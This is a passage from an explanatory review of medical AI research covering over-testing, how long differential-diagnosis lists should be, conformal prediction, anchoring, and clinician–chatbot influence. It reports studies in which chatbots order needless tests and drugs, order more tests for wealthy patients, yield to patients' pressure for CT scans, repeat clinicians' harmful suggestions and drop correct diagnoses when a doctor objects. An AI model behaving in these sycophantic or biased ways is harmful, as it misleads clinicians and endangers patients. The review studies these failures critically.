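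Every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Laboratories usually set the normal range of a blood test to cover 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in 20 gets an abnormal result. With ten unrelated tests, a healthy person's chance of at least one abnormal result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Automated Recommendation System for Clinical Laboratory Tests* lists wrong diagnoses, higher costs and harm from further interventions as possible consequences of such false positives.

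Doctors order too many tests even without chatbots. *The effectiveness of interventions to improve laboratory requesting patterns* cites a meta-analysis of 108 studies in which about 30% of laboratory tests were probably unnecessary. One cause is the fear of missing something, according to *Clinical decision support improves the appropriateness of laboratory test ordering*, and a chatbot's long list of diseases could easily add to that fear. But in that paper's primary care trial, computer advice on which tests to order made doctors' choices more appropriate without increasing diagnostic errors.

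A long list of possible diagnoses could plausibly lead to more tests, but the AMIE trial had no comparison group, so it could not check this. It also matters which diseases make the list long. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that missing a catastrophe and ordering an unnecessary scan are not equivalent errors, and that benchmarks do not test whether a model accounts for the difference.

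Let p be the chance that the woman has a clot, B the benefit of finding it, and C the harm of testing her if she has none. Testing is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(B + C). If finding a clot does 100 times as much good as a needless test does harm, testing is worthwhile at any chance above about 1%. For a strained muscle, which heals by itself, a test may not be worthwhile even at a 50% chance. So a list of eight diagnoses could be too long or too short, depending on the patient.

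### How often chatbots recommend needless tests

The clearest figures come from Si, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases*. They trained people to act as patients with asthma or a dangerous form of angina. In February 2025, the actors had 40 consultations each with GPT-4o, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and primary care doctors in Luohe, China.

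| | Doctors | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 25% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 35% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one inappropriate drug | 20% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Average number of tests | 2.78 | 3.65 | 4.93 |
| Average number of drugs | 0.65 | 5.50 | 5.92 |

GPT-4o ordered only about one more test per consultation than the doctors did. The gap between 35% and 92.5% looks larger because those figures count consultations with at least one needless test, whether there was one or five. The doctors are also a poor standard for how many tests to order, because they missed the diagnosis three times out of four and prescribed a correct drug in only 10% of consultations, and a doctor who does not recognise asthma will order few tests for it.

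Still, some of the chatbots' suggestions are hard to defend. *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare* (Si and Chen, 2025) mentions chatbots suggesting antibiotics and expensive CT scans for a patient wheezing from asthma. In an earlier round of 384 consultations, the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot 3.5 recommended unnecessary tests 92% of the time. It also ordered slightly more tests for patients who said they were well off (an average of 3.26 against 2.93), although their symptoms were the same.

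All these models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed chatbots for care they did not need. On average, the models gave in to 44% of requests for a CT scan but only 27% of requests for opioid painkillers. The paper suggests that this is because the dangers of opioids are vivid and immediate, while the harm from a needless scan, through radiation or a worrying chance finding, comes later and is less visible. These rates measure responses to pressure, so they don't show how often a model would suggest a scan unprompted.

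In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b did recommend PET-CT scans by itself for several patients with head and neck cancer. It never recommended palliative care, and proposed further investigation instead.

Larger models are not all overcautious. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in simulated consultations based on real primary care records. Each model could ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 only failed to manage 13% of the patients a family doctor could have looked after, but it missed 77% of the necessary referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed fewer referrals (40%) but failed to manage 72% of the patients who did not need one, mostly because it sent them to specialists. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy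 (70%) but missed 67% of the necessary referrals.

These models also had trouble choosing tests. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of seven percentage points when they had to order tests themselves instead of receiving the results at the start.

The more accurate of two models can order tests that cost less overall. *MedAction* (2026) used US government fee schedules to estimate the cost of the tests that three models ordered in 100 difficult cases. OpenAI's o3-mini was right in 62% of cases, and its tests cost about $1,160 per case. A smaller model that the researchers had trained to investigate step by step was right in 70%, at about $1,010 per case. Before that training, the same model's tests cost about $840 per case, but it was right in only 46%. These figures cover all the tests ordered, so they do not show how many were unnecessary.

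### The study that found the opposite

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, April 2026) found that differentials were the weakest part of chatbots' medical reasoning. The researchers tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The newest models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, all released in 2025. The researchers revealed each case in stages and asked about the differential, tests, final diagnosis and treatment, among other things. They ran every case three times, for a total of 16,254 responses.

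The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about differentials but did much better on the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that doctors keep several possibilities open and refine them, whereas LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers". If so, the supervisors in the AMIE trial were worried about the wrong problem.

Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, says that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* reported that the chatbots "got it wrong 80% of the time", which sounds as if they misdiagnosed four patients out of five. That figure applies only to the early questions, and only under very strict marking.

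For each question, the models had to select every option that applied. A response failed if it missed a correct option or included a wrong one. With partial credit, the models scored about 75% on the same questions, according to the medical newsletter Peter Attia MD.

The same performance can produce both numbers. Suppose a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right 18% of the time (0.75⁶) and fails the other 82%. Doctors might also fail many questions marked this way, but the study did not include any.

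The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off to compare the basic versions, but people who ask these models difficult medical questions may well have such settings on. The models designed for reasoning still did better overall than the others.

### Can a list be too long and too short?

The two criticisms conflict less than they seem to, because the AMIE trial and the April study used different tasks and nearly opposite scoring. AMIE interviewed a patient and wrote its own list of diagnoses, with no penalty for extra entries. In the April study, the models chose from options somebody else had written and failed if they made even one extra choice.

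On a question with seven options, four of them correct, a model can fail by picking one correct option and stopping, or by picking all seven. The main text of the April study does not separate these two kinds of failure, so we cannot conclude from the failure rate that the models settled on single answers. Some of them may have chosen too many options, which is the fault that AMIE's supervisors described.

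Rao and colleagues also point to the gap between differentials and final diagnoses. But the questions about final diagnoses came later in each case, when the model had more information, which would make them easier for anyone. A better test would count missing and surplus options separately, which the researchers could probably do with the responses they already have.

AMIE also had instructions that the April models lacked. Google designed it to update its differential throughout the conversation and look for gaps in its information, whereas Rao and colleagues gave ordinary models the manual's questions word for word. A model that gives one answer to those questions might give seven if it were set up like AMIE.

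The same answer can list too many diagnoses and anchor on one of them. A chatbot could list ten conditions but treat the first as settled, and counting the conditions would not reveal this.

### Scores that charge for length

The simplest way to penalise padding is to measure precision as well as recall. Precision is the share of listed conditions that belong on the list, and recall is the share of conditions belonging on the list that were included. A list of every disease would have perfect recall but almost no precision. Researchers often combine the two measures as the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. If four conditions belong on a list and a chatbot names eight, including all four, its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 score is 67%.

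A short list can also have low precision. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the chatbots named few conditions, and most of those were irrelevant.

Measuring precision fairly requires physicians to decide which conditions belong on the list, and they may disagree. If the reference standard contains only the final diagnosis, a list of five sensible possibilities would score at most 20%. A chatbot could also improve its score by leaving heart attack off the list for a woman who turned out to have a strained muscle.

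Another common measure, the mean reciprocal rank, gives one point if the correct diagnosis comes first, half a point if it comes second, a third of a point if it comes third and so on. AMIE's counts give an average of 0.68. This score rewards listing the correct diagnosis near the top, but it doesn't penalise padding the list below it.

Scoring could discourage long lists by subtracting a fixed penalty for each entry. The size of the penalty depends on how many extra entries a clinic would read to find one more correct diagnosis. If the limit is 20, the best fixed length is five by AMIE's figures. If the limit is ten, the best length is two. The clinic has to choose this limit, and it should probably set it higher for dangerous diseases than for trivial ones.

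### Letting the length vary

A fixed length is a crude solution because some patients have an obvious bladder infection and others have several illnesses and a vague pain. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, adjusts the length of the list to each case so that the list contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases, called the coverage. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a way to turn a model's raw scores into sets with guaranteed coverage.

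Suppose a clinic has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses and wants 90% coverage.

1. For each past patient, the model gives every candidate disease a probability. The clinic notes the probability that the model gave to the correct one.
2. The clinic sorts these 99 numbers from highest to lowest and takes the 90th. Say it is 4%.
3. For each new patient, the list includes every disease to which the model gives a probability of at least 4%.

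The list may have a single entry when the model strongly favours one disease, but it grows when the model is unsure, so a long list is a sign to the doctor that the case is difficult. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although poor ones make the lists longer. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that better models reached the same coverage with smaller sets.

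The method has worked on exam-style questions. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023), the sets reached the 90% target in every subject, and even those with a single answer came close to it in most subjects. *Raman Spectrum Matching with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) reports a result closer to medicine, from a model that identified bacteria by how they scatter laser light. Lists averaging two candidates contained the right bacterium 90% of the time, and lists averaging seven did so 99% of the time. That increase required about 56 extra entries for each additional success, so guarantees near 100% can require much longer lists.

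Both tasks have a fixed set of possible answers. A chatbot writes its differential in free text, so a clinic would first have to decide which diseases count as candidates and get a usable score for each.

A list can also meet its guarantee and still be too long to be useful. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) applied the standard method to predicting the next word or word fragment in a text. The sets met their 90% target but contained 847 candidates on average. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses medical diagnosis to illustrate the same problem and proposes a variant in which the user chooses the length of the list and the method calculates the coverage that a list of that length can offer. A doctor could then see five conditions and the chance that the right one is missing.

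The 90% figure depends on new patients resembling the past ones. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling old and new patients together would make no statistical difference. A clinic that calibrated its lists on patients like AMIE's, who were younger than its usual patients, could not rely on the 90% for everyone else. It would also have to recalibrate whenever the company updated the model. And if the past diagnoses were wrong, the lists would repeat those errors 90% of the time.

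The 90% is also an average over all patients. A system could list the right diagnosis for nearly everyone with a cold but miss half of the blood clots, and still meet its target because colds are much more common. The clinic could set a separate threshold for clots, but it would need enough past patients with clots, and 99 ordinary urgent care patients may not include any.

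## Does the model hold on to its first hypothesis?

Models often hold on to their first hypothesis, but the usual term for this, anchoring, covers several faults that experiments have only partly separated. In a September 2026 study of triage, six models judged urgency no better after reading a whole conversation than after reading the patient's opening complaint. In another test from the same month, GPT-5.6 identified the disease described first roughly twice as often as an equally severe one described second. But some of the apparent anchoring comes from how researchers scored the answers, and some older models revised their answers too much.

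### How doctors anchor

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Every patient was short of breath and already had a diagnosis of heart failure. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse typed a brief reason for coming in, which mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits.

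Mentioning heart failure in the note should have made little difference, since all the patients had it. But doctors tested for pulmonary embolism in only 8.8% of the patients whose note mentioned heart failure, compared with 13.4% of the others, and did so 15.5 minutes later on average. They diagnosed an embolism during the visit in 0.08% of the first group and 0.23% of the second. Within 30 days the rates were almost equal, at 1.2% and 1.1%, so the mention did not indicate a lower risk of a clot. Doctors had apparently found the clots later in the first group.

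These figures allow for differences such as age and medical history, but the nurses did not mention heart failure at random. Patients whose notes mentioned it had typically had the disease for longer, and they may have told the doctor themselves that it was flaring up again. Ly and colleagues cannot rule out that the patient's account, rather than the note, swayed the doctor. They also think anchoring explains only a small part of late diagnosis. Even when the note did not mention heart failure, doctors found only about a fifth of the embolisms that were eventually diagnosed during the visit itself.

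Anchoring is easy to confuse with premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly. Suppose a doctor suspects a strained muscle in the 54-year-old woman whose chest felt tight after she moved boxes. Settling on that diagnosis without asking about stairs would be premature closure. The doctor would be anchoring if he learned that the tightness comes on when she climbs stairs and still put the strain first. Asking more questions would help with premature closure but not with this anchoring error, because the doctor already has the answer and ignores it.

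### What correct revision looks like

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a new finding should change a belief. Suppose that after hearing about the boxes, the doctor thinks a strained muscle is nine times as likely as angina and, for simplicity, considers nothing else. The woman then says that the tightness comes on when she climbs stairs and fades when she rests. Suppose that 80% of people with angina describe this pattern, but only 5% of people with a strained muscle do. The finding is then 16 times as likely if she has angina, and the doctor should multiply the odds by 16:

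odds of angina = 1/9 × 80/5 = 16/9

The chance of angina rises from 10% to 16/(16 + 9), or 64%. A doctor who raised it only to 20% would be anchoring on the boxes, but jumping to 99% would be overreacting, because a strain is still quite possible.

If the woman had mentioned the stairs first and the boxes later, the result would be the same, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. This assumes that, for a given disease, one finding does not make the other more or less likely. Giving a model the same facts in a different order is therefore a direct test of anchoring. It is a better test than checking whether the model changed its diagnosis, since keeping the first diagnosis is often correct. For example, if the woman had added only that she slept badly, which is about as common with either condition, the doctor's estimate should not have changed.

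### Triage as the conversation unfolds

Most triage tests give the model a complete case. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, had the model read a nurse-patient conversation in stages. The model chose a level of urgency after the first four turns, in which the patient says what is wrong. It chose again after a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the remaining turns, which contain most of the history and vital signs.

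LLMs used real emergency department records to write 425 of the conversations, and two experienced emergency clinicians wrote another 50. The levels came from the Emergency Severity Index, a US scale that runs from 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to 5, for those who need no tests or procedures. Every prompt included the scale's rules.

The researchers measured agreement with the correct levels by quadratic weighted kappa. Each error counts as the square of its size, so an answer one level off costs 1 point and an answer four levels off costs 16. The score compares the average cost with what chance would produce:

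kappa = 1 − (average cost of the model's answers) / (average cost if the same answers were dealt out to patients at random)

Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. A model that chose level 3 for every patient would also score 0, while one that was always off by one level could still score about 0.7.

| Model | Complete record | Opening complaint only | Whole simulated conversation | Whole clinician-written conversation |
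|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

No model triaged significantly better after reading past the opening complaint, and the two Qwen models did significantly worse. Most answers were level 2 or 3, and every model under-triaged the most urgent patients. The models agreed with one another much more than with the correct levels, so a vote among them would not have helped.

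In a further experiment, the models could wait for more of the conversation before answering. Three clinicians did the same task on 50 of the simulated conversations. Most of the models answered after a quarter or half of the later turns, while the clinicians usually waited longer. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, compared with 0.280 for GPT-5.5 and 0.215 for Claude Opus 4.6. The clinicians scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943.

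Stopping before the end of a conversation explains at most part of the gap. When the researchers made the models read all 425 simulated conversations to the end, their scores rose to between 0.33 and 0.46, still far below the clinicians'. Missing information cannot explain the rest, since the clinicians did very well with the same kind of conversation.

### Does the order matter, or the complaint?

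Srirag and colleagues then deleted or moved parts of the simulated conversations to see which parts the models relied on. Deleting the opening complaint lowered the scores at the first checkpoint by 0.03 to 0.21, depending on the model. Deleting up to half of the later turns hardly changed the scores. The researchers conclude that the models anchor on the complaint.

But the effect of the opening faded as the conversation went on. Once a model had read everything else, the missing complaint lowered its score by only 0.01 to 0.09. The drop was statistically clear for three of the six models, which did not include Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5. This is probably because patients keep referring to their main problem, so a model can work it out from what they say later.

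Changing the order of the conversation had even less effect. No model's final score changed measurably when the researchers moved the complaint to the end or shuffled the whole conversation, though individual answers may have changed in ways that cancelled out. A model that anchored on the first information it received should have scored worse when the conversation opened with a question about allergies. These models seem to give the complaint too much weight wherever it appears, and the other facts too little. This can harm a patient as much as anchoring can, but putting the facts in a better order would not fix it.

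### Facts noticed but not used

A model could neglect the later turns because it misses the facts in them or because it fails to use those facts. Based on three tests, Srirag and colleagues argue that it fails to use them.

The researchers first removed the opening of each conversation and asked each model to work out the main complaint from the rest. The models' answers were fairly close in meaning to the real complaints. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs in the later turns. In the simulated conversations, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 signs for the most urgent patients and 1.8 for the least urgent. In the clinician-written conversations, the averages were 5.0 and 0.8. So these models did identify the facts that should have raised the urgency.

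The last test measured the probability each model gave to the correct level at each checkpoint. The researchers expressed this as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, which rises as the probability falls. Average surprisal rose between the start and end of the simulated conversations in all four models tested, by 0.74 to 1.82, so the typical probability of the correct level fell to about half of its starting value in the least affected model and about a sixth in the most affected one.

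This is good evidence that something goes wrong after the model has read the facts, but the researchers did not show both halves of the argument in the same model, except on the easier task of guessing the complaint. Only Claude and GPT-5.5 listed warning signs, and the researchers measured surprisal only in the four open models, whose probabilities they could read. Surprisal could also rise because a model becomes more confident in general without changing its answers, since it would then give less probability to the correct level whenever it is wrong.

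The researchers tried three common remedies:

- switching on the model's reasoning mode, which they had left off in the main test;
- telling the model to extract the clinical facts, plan which rule applied and then carry out the plan;
- taking the most common of five answers.

None of them made the later turns useful, and most lowered the scores. At the end of the simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.35 to 0.29 with reasoning on and to 0.26 with the planning instruction. A few scores rose slightly, such as GPT-5.5's from 0.32 to 0.37 with reasoning, but that was after the opening complaint alone.

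Nobody yet knows what happens inside the models in these cases. Outside medicine, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) traced the effect of an irrelevant number to particular internal pathways in small Qwen and Llama models.

### How far to trust simulated conversations

Scores fell less on the clinician-written conversations, where models finished between 0.48 and 0.63, not far below their scores on the complete records. The cases were different and there were only 50, so each score is uncertain by roughly 0.15 to 0.25 either way. But part of the steep fall from records to LLM-written conversations may come from something unusual in how LLMs write patients' dialogue. Scores also did not improve significantly over the later turns of the clinician-written conversations, so that finding does not depend on LLM-written dialogue.

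The comparison with clinicians used only simulated conversations, where the models did worst. The three clinicians also co-authored the paper. They had between three months and two years of emergency work and a guide to the scale on screen, but did not see the correct answers or one another's. Even so, scores around 0.9 are surprisingly high for a task that working triage nurses often get wrong, and the comparison is worth repeating with outside clinicians and the clinician-written cases.

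Real patients also interrupt themselves, misunderstand questions and change their story. Privacy rules prevent researchers from accessing most recordings of such conversations, so it is unclear whether the problem would be better or worse with real patients.

### When the patient has two diseases

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the effect of order in a benchmark where a model interviews a simulated patient with up to four diseases. The model can ask up to 20 questions and must then name all the diseases. None of the six models tested, which included GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, named exactly the right set in more than 10% of interviews.

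To test for anchoring, the researchers created simulated patients with two equally severe diseases and had GPT-5.6 interview each patient twice, starting with findings from a different disease each time. GPT-5.6 identified the opening disease about twice as often as the other, and its most common answer was the opening disease alone. Because each disease came first in one of the interviews, the gap cannot come from one being easier to recognise.

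The opening affects the questions as well as the conclusion. A model that suspects asthma will ask about wheezing and may never ask about the patient's bladder. In a separate group of patients with respiratory diseases, GPT-5.6 learned less from each question than a simple decision tree that always asked the question that would reduce uncertainty most. Poor questions were only part of the problem, because GPT-5.6 still missed many of the pairs when it received the answers the tree had collected, or even the patient's full record. A simple statistical program recovered most of them from the same record, but the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers could fit such a program to patients generated by the same rules.

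GPT-5.6 found the second disease in 51% of interviews when the first few symptoms included two that both diseases can cause, compared with 37% when all the opening symptoms pointed to the first disease. However, the share of interviews in which it named both diseases rose only from 27% to 32%.

To test whether premature closure was the main problem, the researchers made GPT-5.6 keep asking questions after it would have stopped. After 20 questions, it had found an average of 1.3 diseases in patients who had two, and 1.9 in patients who had four. The extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

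The calculation about the woman's chest assumed that she had either a strained muscle or angina. After a weekend of moving boxes she could easily have both, so evidence for a strain is no reason to rule out angina. Kesmen and colleagues suggest that models miss the second disease because they assume one diagnosis can gain support only if another loses it. Doctors also tend to look for a single explanation, often sensibly, and a model may have learned the habit from medical texts. In this test, though, the model was instructed not to stop at one diagnosis.

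The researchers used synthetic patients and combined their diseases by rule, so the rates do not apply to a clinic. But because the study swapped the openings, it is the strongest evidence that a 2026 model favours the information it receives first.

### Agents that order their own tests

An LLM agent chooses its own next step, such as which test to order. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026), 32 models investigated 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first clinic visit to the full genetic results. In each round, the agent requested one item at a time, then gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

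The agents often stopped requesting information too early. They requested about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which included the genetic results that guide treatment. Models that requested more were generally more accurate, but this does not prove that requesting more made them accurate, since a better model may be better at both. The highest overall score was 68%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

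Of the 323 cases in which the first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, 212 (66%) still had a wrong or incomplete diagnosis in the last round. Braitsch and colleagues call this pronounced anchoring, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the standard for a full answer also rose from round to round. "Acute myeloid leukaemia" might be a full answer early on, while the last round required the exact genetic subtype and risk group.

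The count can be misleading. In one case, most models correctly diagnosed a bone-marrow disorder in the first round and then, as a doctor should, changed the diagnosis to leukaemia when the evidence changed. Yet 26 of the 29 initially correct answers were scored as having deteriorated, because the revised diagnoses lacked part of the full classification. Across all cases, completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17% in the first round to 12% in the last.

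By the paper's own counts, 66% of wrong or incomplete diagnoses stayed that way, and 49% of correct ones stayed correct. The ratio is about 1.3, although the paper describes wrong diagnoses as persisting at nearly twice the rate of correct ones.

The differences between models are more useful to anyone choosing one. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its faulty first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model need not hold on to an early error.

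Braitsch and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.6 to check the written reasoning of 17 models for thinking errors. It found errors in 8.8% of 1,008 passages, most often premature closure, anchoring, and stopping the search after one plausible explanation. It rated 91% of the passages as high-quality reasoning, although many led to incomplete or wrong answers. Doctors therefore cannot assume that a model has considered everything it should have just because its explanation is well argued.

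### Models that revise too much

A model can also change its answer too much when new evidence arrives. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with the exact Bayesian answer in a simple coin-flipping task. Each model saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and predicted the next flip after each. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct chance of heads is (1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far). After three heads in four flips, for example, it is 4/6, or 67%.

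The smaller models' estimates stayed too close to 50%, which resembles anchoring. Larger models moved their estimates in the right direction but often went much too far, close to certainty. The team tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, all far behind the models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would do. But they show that a remedy for anchoring could push a model's estimates too far.

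BayesBench also includes a triage task in which another model plays the patient. It presents the same symptoms as four kinds of patient: one who reports them accurately, one who exaggerates them, one who plays them down, and one who has already settled on a diagnosis from the internet. A good triage system should notice how the patient describes symptoms and adjust for it, for example by giving less weight to "the worst pain ever" from somebody who says it about everything.

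The larger models recognised the patient's style well. By the middle of the conversation, the best gave the correct style a probability of about 80%. But their errors about urgency stayed roughly the same as more symptoms came in. Several models judged urgency better when the researchers added the model's own guess about the patient's style to the question. These models had apparently inferred something useful but failed to apply it, much like the models that listed warning signs in the Srirag study.

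Even when patients gave accurate information, the models pushed cases towards the extremes. They recognised emergencies almost perfectly but also labelled between 54% and 95% of urgent, non-emergency cases as emergencies, depending on the model. Five of the seven models did worse when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the same facts, while the two largest showed no clear difference.

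The patients in this test exaggerated everything, which anxious people rarely do. Besides style, a doctor's stated diagnosis can sway a model, and so can a friend's reassurance, which shifted ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases.

### AMIE's certainty, turn by turn

Of the evidence here, only AMIE's comes from conversations with real patients. During the Boston trial, AMIE kept a private list of possible diagnoses, each with a probability, and updated it after every turn. Brodeur and colleagues later used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract these lists and mark them against the final diagnosis.

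AMIE's confidence rose as each conversation went on, and it rose about as much when the final list was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did not indicate its accuracy. In the psychiatric triage test, chatbots also reported high confidence every time they missed an emergency.

In the conversations that ended well, AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were usually already much more accurate after the patient's first message than in the other conversations. They also improved with further turns, while the other lists did not. Brodeur and colleagues reasonably compare this lack of improvement to premature closure in doctors. It looks more like anchoring, though, because AMIE kept asking questions and grew more certain without getting closer to the diagnosis.

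Anchoring may not explain these failures, because some diagnoses depend on a physical examination or a blood test and could not have been made from a text conversation. Even an ideal reasoner might have started badly in those cases and failed to improve, though it should not have become more certain. The physicians who scored AMIE's final lists found the eventual diagnosis missing in only ten of 98 cases, so the unsuccessful group was probably very small. In addition, one Gemini model's output was scored by another Gemini model that had been given the final diagnosis.

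The doctors in the trial never saw these private lists. Brodeur and colleagues doubt that seeing AMIE's reasoning would have improved the doctors' diagnoses, because a doctor could not have told from the rising probabilities whether a diagnosis was correct.

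## Do clinicians and chatbots pull each other towards wrong diagnoses?

Clinicians and chatbots can each pull the other towards a wrong diagnosis. When a doctor's notes left out the right diagnosis, models became about five percentage points less likely to list it. When researchers planted errors in a chatbot's advice, doctors scored 14 points lower than colleagues who received accurate advice. But in several trials where researchers left the advice unaltered, doctors did better with an LLM than without one.

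### What a doctor's list does to the model's

Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the tight chest asks a chatbot for a second opinion. He describes the case and says he is considering a strained muscle, acid reflux or a panic attack, but he doesn't mention angina.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a message using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran the cases on eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Different settings for how much a model reasons before it answers brought the total to 21 configurations.

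The researchers ran each configuration on every case 20 times under three conditions. In the first, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and the expert's suggested next steps. In the third, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis from that list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the doctor.

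Expert notes made all 21 model configurations more likely to include the correct diagnosis, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading notes lowered that likelihood by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

Some of the 20-point gain may come from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. The share of answers that included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share that included at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. All 21 configurations also put the correct diagnosis first more often, which is harder to explain by copying unless the order of the expert's list revealed the answer. Lopez and colleagues say they cannot separate better reasoning from copying.

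The gain is also less useful than its size suggests, because it occurred when the doctor had already listed the right diagnosis and the model's answer could at most confirm it or move it up the list. The loss was smaller, but it occurred when the doctor had missed the diagnosis, which is when a second opinion matters most.

The misleading notes left out the right diagnosis, as the doctor in the example left out angina, but did not argue for a wrong one. The model could list at most seven diagnoses, so each one it copied may have replaced one it would have produced on its own. The doctor would then see a list that looks independent and agrees with his own, and might reasonably feel more confident. Lopez and colleagues consider this kind of agreement harder to detect than open flattery.

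### Harmful suggestions that come back

The misleading notes contained 246 next steps that clinicians had rated as harmful, on a scale from mild harm to death. The table shows what share of these steps the models repeated, averaged over the 21 configurations.

| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
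| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The first column overstates the danger to a doctor who asks once, because it counts a harmful step even if it appeared in only one run out of 20. It also includes bad suggestions the model would have made anyway. Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but the misleading notes raised the share of harmful steps in its average answer by no more than about half a percentage point, compared with 34 points for GPT-4o.

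The second column shows what would remain if a hospital ran the model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in most runs. Ten configurations would then repeat none of the potentially fatal steps. However, part of this improvement comes from how the comparison is made, since a doctor who asked once would seldom have seen the rare steps that the filter removes. The filter also does little about errors that a model makes consistently. GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps, and Llama 3.3 70B repeated 33%.

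Filtering also has drawbacks. It kept 73% of the expert's helpful steps but removed about 21%, and it requires 20 answers to every question.

### Telling the model that the doctor is unsure

A simpler remedy is to warn the model that the doctor may be wrong. The researchers tried this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They added a statement from the doctor beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", a system prompt describing the doctor as inexperienced, or both.

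Without a warning, misleading notes reduced GPT-5's chance of listing the correct diagnosis by 10.4 percentage points, and the other two models' by about three. Each of the three warnings prevented this drop, and expert notes still helped about as much as before. The warnings helped less with ranking, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash put the correct diagnosis first hardly any more often than without a warning.

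Warnings also reduced the share of harmful steps that the models repeated in most runs, from 23% to 3% for mild steps and from 8% to 0.5% for severe ones. They had little effect on potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 41% of those at least once without a warning and 37% to 52% with one, depending on the wording. The percentages imply that there were only 27 such steps, so these differences amount to a few steps.

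A doctor who has missed a diagnosis often feels sure and would not think to express doubt. But expressing doubt did no apparent harm when the doctor was right, so software could add a statement of doubt to every request.

### What it means when the model gives in

Doctors can also argue with a model. Lopez and colleagues asked each model to choose one diagnosis, then had a simulated doctor object. The doctor argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it was right.

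| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
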